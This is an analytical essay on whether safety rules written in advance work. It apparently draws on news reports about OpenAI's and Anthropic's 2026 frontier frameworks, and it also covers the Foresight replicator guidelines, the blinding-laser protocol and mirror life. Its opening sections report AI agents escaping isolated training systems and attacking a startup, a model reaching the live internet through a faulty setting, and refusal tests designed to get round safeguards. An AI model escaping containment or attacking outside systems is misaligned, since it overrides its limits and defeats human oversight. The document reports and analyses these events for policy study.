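Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested the expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity. In the replay, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, which would have left more than 30 hours to respond before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is only modest evidence that the system would catch a different incident, because a system designed after an incident should be able to detect that one.

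Anyone testing a replicator would face the same danger, because the sealed trials meant to prove that it could not copy itself in nature would also be when it could first escape.

### What OpenAI paused for Astra

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was not involved in the breach. On 6 August 2026, the company concluded from several days of tests that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began to monitor Astra throughout training and testing.

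The pauses had different causes and lengths:

- After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped certain advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its systems.
- It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.
- It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

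The affected training used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI set no end date for the pause. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, who said work would stop until it met the new requirements, however long that took: "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

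On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical. The model had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In work led by human experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

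In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still complied with about one in twelve, so OpenAI also relied on other safeguards, including classifiers and limits on who could use the advanced cyber abilities. In a test based on the July breach, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards did so in 56 per cent of runs.

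OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced the Critical designation and the adequacy of the safeguards together, so the model was never officially both Critical and unsafe to develop further. Outsiders could not tell whether the rule would have stopped the project if the safeguards had not been ready.

The two announcements do not name the people who made these decisions. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders make them, advised by its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind the assessments. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

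### Rewriting the rules afterwards

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated from 2023. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists safeguards earlier in development and closer monitoring among the changes. Constantin reported that the monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing required.

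OpenAI needed it again within weeks. On 20 September a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons.

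On 18 November OpenAI described its new practices more fully in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It runs advanced training without live internet access. It uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the isolated systems, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

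These practices correct the earlier neglect of testing. But OpenAI set them out in a blog post, and is not known to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November. The post also says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear which decisions must go to the group. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and Europe. It did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which still contains the company's own rules.

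Anthropic also kept revising its framework. By July 2026 it had reached version 3.4, the ninth version in less than three years and the fifth in less than five months. The framework's threshold for automating AI research depends partly on whether the rate of AI progress has doubled. Among other changes in July, Anthropic decided not to count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

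In November METR, which had examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI. The policy's threshold is similar, but it covers progress in general and compares it with the fastest sustained rate achieved without significant help from AI. On 19 November Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a machine-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times article, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This summary is weak evidence, and it does not establish that the company had crossed the threshold.

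On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's behaviour. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that he would extend the delay if progress was too slow. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company would also avoid using it for research to make future models more capable.

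Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing in October. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably took place, since false statements to investors carry legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when to end it.

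Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI's leaders intend their proposed capability limits partly to keep careful companies from falling behind. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that they acknowledged the September pause had put OpenAI at some disadvantage to its competitors.

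### Did the rules hold?

Supporters of the frameworks can argue that they worked because they forced both companies to delay and to build safeguards. The best evidence is ASL-3, for which Anthropic wrote the rule first, built classifiers to satisfy it, and applied them even though it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI also acted quickly on its 2023 threshold, telling the public and pausing some of its work within a day of deciding that Astra might be Critical.

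The other delays are weaker evidence that the rules had an effect. The two-week halt in the summer followed the Hugging Face breach, and the 11-day halt in September followed another escape. No threshold triggered either halt. Anthropic announced its six-week delay nine months after dropping its promise to pause, and nothing in its published policy clearly required the delay. A company that fears an accident, a lawsuit or a new law has reasons to slow down even without a framework.

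Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened some of their rules, but neither simply abandoned its rules when they became inconvenient. Anthropic removed its most demanding promise before it had to keep it, and turned the stronger security standard it had planned for later models into a recommendation for the whole industry. OpenAI replaced a fixed threshold for release with a judgement about whether safeguards were sufficient. A critic can cite these changes as evidence that the companies weakened their rules when they became burdensome. However, Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI accepted a large computing bill for monitoring.

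The size of the burden on companies explains much of this pattern. The companies accepted delays of a few weeks and a 20 per cent increase in computing. Anthropic would not promise in advance to stop for as long as necessary while its competitors continued, and no company has yet stopped in this way under its framework. The evidence therefore supports relying on a voluntary framework for safeguards that a company can build in weeks or months, but gives little reason to expect an open-ended halt.

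Cost also probably doesn't explain every revision. Anthropic dropped its three-month testing interval because the rush was making the tests worse. In 2024 it stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards when a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own, because it no longer thought that those abilities, at the level it had first set, justified them. People who write rules for an unknown technology should expect to make such corrections, and critics who count each one as a retreat would discourage them from admitting mistakes.

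### Clauses about changing the rules

Drafters can tell corrections from retreats more easily if they decide in advance how the rules may be changed. At Anthropic, amendments to the company's safety policy are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. Since April 2026 the trust has had the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports, but the board can still loosen the policy over the trust's objections.

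Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give any notice. The company records each change and the reasons for it, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists recent amendments. These records let readers see what changed and why, but don't give them time to object beforehand. A longer notice period would also stop a company from relaxing a standard just before having to meet it. If loosened rules had taken effect only after 90 days, the narrower insider standard of 14 May 2025 would have started on 12 August, nearly three months after the release of Claude Opus 4.

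Notice matters less for stricter rules, which should be able to take effect at once. One possible clause is:

*The board may tighten any rule immediately. A change that loosens a threshold, test or safeguard takes effect 90 days after publication and does not apply to any model already in training. Before it takes effect, an outside reviewer must publish an opinion on it. If it is unclear whether a change loosens the rules, the company must treat it as loosening them.*

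The last sentence covers changes like the July revision of the AI research threshold, which a company can call a clarification and a critic can call a higher bar. Because the rule excludes models in training, a company isn't tempted to adjust a rule after seeing the first results. But 90 days is a long time if a safeguard proves harmful, for instance by blocking urgent security repairs. The drafter could let the board suspend a rule for two weeks in an emergency if it publishes the reason the same day.

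Some clauses should be harder to change than others. Rules about methods, such as the Monterey group's encryption rule, need to stay flexible. Stronger protection suits the duties that a company will most want to escape when they apply:

- stopping work when safeguards are missing
- telling the public that a model may have crossed a threshold
- giving outside reviewers the evidence

There is no point in protecting a promise that a developer will not keep, so a small duty that applies whatever competitors do may be worth more than a large one with a wide exception. Anthropic's commitment to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections is one example. Williams and Freund suggest others, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and a board vote before the release of any model above a certain capability.

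The drafter also has to keep the rules from being neglected, as the Foresight guidelines were after 2006. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI assesses its Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year, and named officers, including the head of safety systems and the general counsel, can propose updates.

A company that writes its own amendment clause can also amend that clause. To prevent this, it has to give someone else the power to refuse changes, for example by granting the trust a veto or by signing a contract with an outside body. Legislators can impose a limit without the company's consent. In his November essay, Amodei called for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Under such a law, Anthropic could still revise its policy, but it could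 not use a revision to train or release a model that the law blocked.

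## Judging what rules written in advance have achieved

Anthropic and OpenAI have applied their frameworks to real models and revised them as the models improved, so outsiders have a record to judge them by. The Foresight guidelines left no such record. Nobody has built an artificial replicator, so the lack of known escapes since 1999 doesn't show that the guidelines worked.

A long run without accidents is evidence for a rule only if accidents were possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology already in use has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident each year, and that an effective rule would cut this to 2 per cent. The chance of ten years without an accident is

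0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 if the rule is useless

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 if the rule works

Someone who started with even odds that the rule works should now be about 70 per cent confident that it does. If nobody builds the technology, an accident-free record is certain whether or not the rule works, so the odds stay even however many years pass.

Five other effects leave traces even if the technology never arrives:

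- **Compliance:** someone follows the rule when it costs them something.
- **Changed designs:** engineers choose a safer design because of the rule.
- **Shared vocabulary:** people outside the drafting group use its terms and distinctions.
- **Influence on later rules or law:** other rule-makers borrow from the text.
- **Trained people:** someone learns to think about the risk who otherwise would not have.

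What each rule achieved depends on what would have happened without it. A citation shows only that a writer had heard of the rule. A phrase borrowed from the rule is better evidence, and so is a decision that somebody reversed soon after reading the rule, especially if the person reporting the reversal has no stake in the rule's success.

There is almost no evidence about compliance with the Foresight guidelines. Zyvex stated its support but gave up nothing by doing so, since it had no replicator. Freitas and Merkle supported an earlier version in their 2004 book, as Jacobstein mentions in version 6, but both had helped to draft the guidelines. They quote a more detached reader, Freeman Dyson, who thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious" but could be relaxed later.

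### Did the guidelines change any designs?

Designs moved from replicators to factories, as the drafters wanted, but by Drexler's account that shift began well before the Monterey workshop. According to Jacobstein, version 4 included a new guideline based on the 2004 paper by Phoenix and Drexler, so on this point the designs changed before the rules did.

The guidelines may have had some indirect influence. Phoenix and Drexler put the word "safe" in their title, and Drexler had spent three days at Monterey discussing how replicators might go wrong. But he had already written about safeguards in 1986, so his concern about replicators was older than the guidelines and could have led to both the rules and the factory.

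Engineers may also avoid self-copying for reasons unrelated to safety, such as performance. Freitas and Merkle argue that a medical device should not replicate inside a patient, partly because a device made in a factory and then injected can be simpler, smaller and more efficient.

A rule that makes the product worse is a better test of whether the guidelines influenced designers. Encrypting a blueprint so that any error destroys it adds complexity without improving output, so a designer who did this would probably be doing it for safety. No engineer outside the drafting group is known to have done it because the guidelines recommended it.

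### The dialogue that "has happened"

The Monterey group's long-term goal was a dialogue and a set of guidelines useful to policymakers, the public and researchers. Jacobstein wrote in 2006, "We believe that this has happened," but did not say how this could be verified.

There was certainly some dialogue. Between 2000 and 2003 he moderated several seminars at the Aspen Institute, a forum for policy discussion, that drew on the guidelines. He names thirteen people who commented before he wrote version 5, including Bill Joy, the field's best-known critic. Only three of the thirteen had been at Monterey.

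The guidelines also prompted at least one argument about policy. In 2006 Martine Rothblatt proposed replacing the ban on autonomous replicators with a treaty organisation that would hold the exclusive right to produce them. Lewis reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that the world would need self-replicating nanotechnology as part of any immune system against hostile replicators. Even the disagreements took place in a small circle. Rothblatt and Kurzweil were both among Jacobstein's thirteen commentators, and Lewis, who thought the guidelines addressed the wrong problem, ran the company that maintained the Foresight Institute's website.

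The public was mostly absent from the discussion of nanotechnology. At the March 2005 workshop recorded by the National Research Council, Jane Macoubrie described a 2004 national survey of 1,536 people. Just over half had heard nothing about nanotechnology of any kind, and another 32 per cent had heard only a little.

The guidelines' vocabulary did not spread far either. Their most useful distinction is between a machine that can copy itself unaided and a factory that cannot, but the National Research Council's 2006 chapter on responsible development uses neither "replicator" nor "productive nanosystem".

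The evidence on training is slightly better. For version 4 of the Foresight guidelines, Glenn Reynolds had his law students examine existing arms treaties, and they found that the treaties might not cover weapons based on molecular nanotechnology (MNT). The result is modest, but the students would probably not have studied the question otherwise.

The University of South Carolina ran a much larger project, for which the National Science Foundation announced $1.3 million in August 2003. Its researchers planned to compare the meanings of "self-replication", from growing nanotubes to building assemblers, and to work out which risks were quantifiable. The available evidence doesn't show that the guidelines led to this project. Freitas and Merkle, who had good reason to mention any connection to the guidelines, link it instead to a 2001 report from the foundation.

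### A borrowed phrase in the 2003 bill

The best evidence that the guidelines had influence comes from Congress. Freitas and Merkle write that after Christine Peterson and Kurzweil testified in April 2003, the two were asked to advise on amendments to the part of the nanotechnology bill about ethics and society. They write that the guidelines "were subsequently employed in producing the wording of an amendment". No known independent account confirms this, but the amendment's wording can be compared with that of the guidelines.

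| Foresight guidelines, June 2000 | Study topics in the House bill, May 2003 | Final law, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| No replication "in a natural, uncontrolled environment" | Self-replicating machines, and their release in natural environments | Kept |
| Restrict "distribution of molecular manufacturing development capability" | "Distribution of molecular manufacturing development" | Dropped |
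| Encrypt blueprints and instructions | Encryption | Kept |
| Leave room for defensive measures | Defensive technologies | Kept |
| Nothing | Human brain extenders | Became "enhancement of human intelligence" |
| Nothing | Developing artificial intelligence (AI) | Kept |

The second row is the strongest evidence that the wording was borrowed. "Distribution of molecular manufacturing development" hardly makes sense without the missing word "capability", and two writers are unlikely to have come up with such an awkward phrase separately. Encryption is also an odd topic for a nanotechnology bill unless its author knew the argument about mutating blueprints.

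Other influences explain the House's interest. In the papers for the April hearing, the U.S. House of Representatives credited Joy's article with energising the debate, although many experts had dismissed his predictions. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) describes a "spirited debate" about gray goo when the Science Committee revised the bill. Fiction such as Michael Crichton's *Prey* had fed the concern. Two members, Brad Sherman and Chris Bell, wanted 5 per cent of the research money set aside for ethical and social questions, the same share as in the Human Genome Project. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reports that the floor debate lasted almost three hours and centred on nanotechnology's possible effects on society.

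So the worry came largely from elsewhere, though some of the words probably came from the guidelines. Peterson, who helped draft them, could have suggested the same topics from memory, but that would still be a form of influence.

Freitas and Merkle underestimated their own side's success. In a footnote, they regret that the final law called only for a study of molecular self-assembly. They had quoted section 5(b) of the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, but section 5(c) requires the wider study of safety rules and keeps most of the House's list.

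The last trace of the law's list is in the National Research Council's 2006 review, which repeats it in an appendix, the *Statement of Task*. The review's chapter on responsible development is mostly about the safety of nanomaterials and does not discuss replicators or encryption. Its one formal recommendation is for more research on how nanomaterials affect health and the environment.

In an endnote to the chapter, the National Research Council cites Jacobstein's talk and two others for the remark that experts had raised ethical concerns. The chapter also mentions Asilomar, the precedent the guidelines rely on, but cites a speaker from the Naval Research Laboratory for it. Citation therefore did not match influence in these two cases. The law seems to have borrowed from the guidelines without naming them, and the review shows no sign of having used them even though it cites their main author.

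Topics that the guidelines left out received at least as much attention in the act as those they covered. The U.S. Congress mentioned enhanced human intelligence and AI twice, once in the list of study topics and once among the concerns that the whole federal programme had to consider.

### Harm the guidelines could have done

An unnecessary rule can still waste attention. Rothblatt and Lewis both thought the guidelines focused too much on replication, but there is little sign that the guidelines diverted much public money. At the March 2005 workshop, the director of the federal coordination office put planned spending at $38.5 million for research on health, safety and the environment, and $42.6 million for ethical, legal and communication work. South Carolina's $1.3 million, only part of which concerned self-replication, is small by comparison.

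The guidelines might also have frightened people. Macoubrie, who ran discussion groups as well as the survey, told the National Research Council workshop that participants based their concerns largely on experience, not on fear of runaway robots. At least two-thirds did not trust government or industry leaders to manage the risks. But surveys of the public would not detect an effect on the few hundred scientists and officials whom the Monterey group most needed to win over. Jacobstein's admission that talk of long-term risks "made acceptance difficult" suggests that there was such an effect.

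The other danger is false assurance. In version 6, Jacobstein calls some replicator designs "inherently safe" and says that layers of controls could make replicators "arbitrarily safe". He adds that no technology is absolutely safe, but a company could easily quote "inherently safe" and leave out that caveat. No developer relied on the guidelines, which limited their benefits but also meant that they could not lead a developer to build something dangerous.

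### The ban on blinding lasers

States have sometimes agreed to ban a weapon before armies made much use of it. At a conference in Vienna in October 1995, they adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. The protocol came into force in July 1998, and more than 100 states have accepted it.

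The protocol defines precisely what it bans. It prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, which means the naked eye or an eye with ordinary corrective lenses. Blindness counts as permanent if it is irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling. Seriously disabling means eyesight worse than 20/200 using both eyes, which any optician can measure. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read what a person with normal sight can read at 200 feet.

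The negotiators could be this precise because the technology already existed. Lasers were common military equipment, the United States had prototypes that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser for export. The protocol was pre-emptive only in that it came before widespread use. Doctors also knew what a laser does to a retina, whereas Drexler and Smalley disagreed about whether an assembler would work.

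The protocol still has gaps. It bans use and transfer but not development or possession, and it sets up no inspections. It also does not cover blindness incidental to a lawful use, such as aiming a laser at an enemy's optical equipment. A government could therefore build a laser to target gunsights, knowing that it would also blind the people looking through them.

Blinding lasers have not become a regular weapon of war. Armies could have had them and mostly went without, so their absence, unlike that of replicators, is evidence that the rule had an effect. There is also some evidence of a changed decision, since the US Department of Defense renounced lasers designed to blind in September 1995 and the army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser system that autumn.

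But the American policy came a month before the protocol, so the finished text cannot have caused it. The negotiations may have, or the accompanying campaign by the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. Armies also had their own reasons to avoid the weapon, since rifles could already disable enemy soldiers and every government could foresee its own troops being blinded. If generals saw little value in the weapon, many would have gone without it anyway.

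### The effort to prevent mirror life

The present-day effort most similar to the Monterey project concerns mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules have two possible mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Their proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, although chemists have made mirror-image proteins, including enzymes that copy mirror-image DNA.

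In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that immune systems might largely fail to detect a mirror bacterium, because the molecules that recognize and destroy microbes have to fit their targets as a glove fits a hand. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it either. It would struggle to digest most natural food, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and engineers could enable it to use others. The scientists feared that it could spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

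This closely resembles Drexler's 1986 warning about artificial bacteria that outcompete real ones. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, about as far off as some researchers placed assemblers in 2000. Their rule was that nobody should create mirror life, even with built-in containment, and funders should not pay for attempts, unless compelling new evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They were stricter about containment than the Monterey group, which would have allowed replicators with suitable safeguards.

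They were also aimed at identifiable people. Synthetic biologists knew whether they were working towards a mirror cell, and their funders could refuse to pay. Adamala complied by giving up her own work towards one, and nobody made a similar sacrifice to follow the Foresight guidelines. Her decision is weaker evidence that the published rule works, because she changed her mind while studying the risks and then helped to write the rule.

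During 2025 the debate moved from whether to ban mirror life to where to draw the line. Scientists discussed this in February at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, in June at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in September in Manchester. A mirror bacterium is easy to define, but a rule covering only the finished organism might take effect too late. Some researchers wanted to stop earlier, for example at a mirror-image ribosome, the machine that would let a cell make its own mirror proteins. Others objected that such a ribosome could produce useful drugs, since the body breaks down mirror-image molecules slowly. The Monterey group faced the same choice between describing a device and describing an ability.

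Enforcement was still developing. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025, but its recommendations are not binding. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life in its annual statement on threats to humanity and complained that the international community still had no plan for dealing with it.

### Comparing the three cases

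| | Target | Addressee | Enforcement | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight guidelines, 1999–2006 | Broad and changing: MNT, replicators, then productive nanosystems | Nearly everybody, but no developer of replicators | None | Probable traces in a 2003 law, no known changed design, no replicator built |
| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Exact: lasers designed to blind permanently | States | Treaty obligation without inspections | No regular battlefield use, one American system cancelled |
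| Mirror-life effort, since 2024 | Exact for the organism, disputed for the steps towards it | Scientists and funders | Voluntary refusal, with no international plan by January 2026 | At least one researcher stopped, no mirror bacterium built |

Judging by the table, early rules seem to work better when they have an exact target and the people or organizations meant to follow them already exist. This may well be true, but three cases are too few to establish it.

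The three cases differ in too many ways for anyone to tell which feature made the difference. Four yes-or-no features, such as an exact target, a known addressee, legal force, and a weapon or product that few people want, already give 16 possible combinations, and three cases can cover at most three of them.

Other cases do not fit this pattern. In 1899 states meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. The ban had a clear target, was addressed to states and had the force of a treaty. Several major powers declined to renew it in 1907, and aircraft bombed cities in the First World War. Jacobstein himself points to the treaty banning biological weapons, which he says was being violated on a massive scale "even before the ink was dry".

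The balloon case suggests that a rule's success may depend mostly on how much people want what it forbids. Bombing from the air was very useful to armies, while blinding lasers added little to what rifles could already do. Precise wording could then accompany success without causing it, since negotiators agree more easily on exact words when few of them are giving up anything they value.

The cases that come to mind are also a biased sample. The laser protocol is well known because it seems to have worked, and the Foresight guidelines because their subject was so dramatic. Comparisons rarely include codes that were written and then forgotten. The observation periods are also unequal, since the protocol has had three decades in which to fail and the mirror-life effort has had about two years.

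A stronger study would select early rules by a fixed criterion, such as every safety code a scientific society issued in a given decade, before looking at what became of them. It would then search grant files, minutes and design records for decisions that changed because of a rule. Nobody collected most of that evidence for the Foresight guidelines, but funders could still collect it for mirror life. They could record now which laboratories are working on mirror-image ribosomes and what they plan to build, then ask in five years which plans changed and why.
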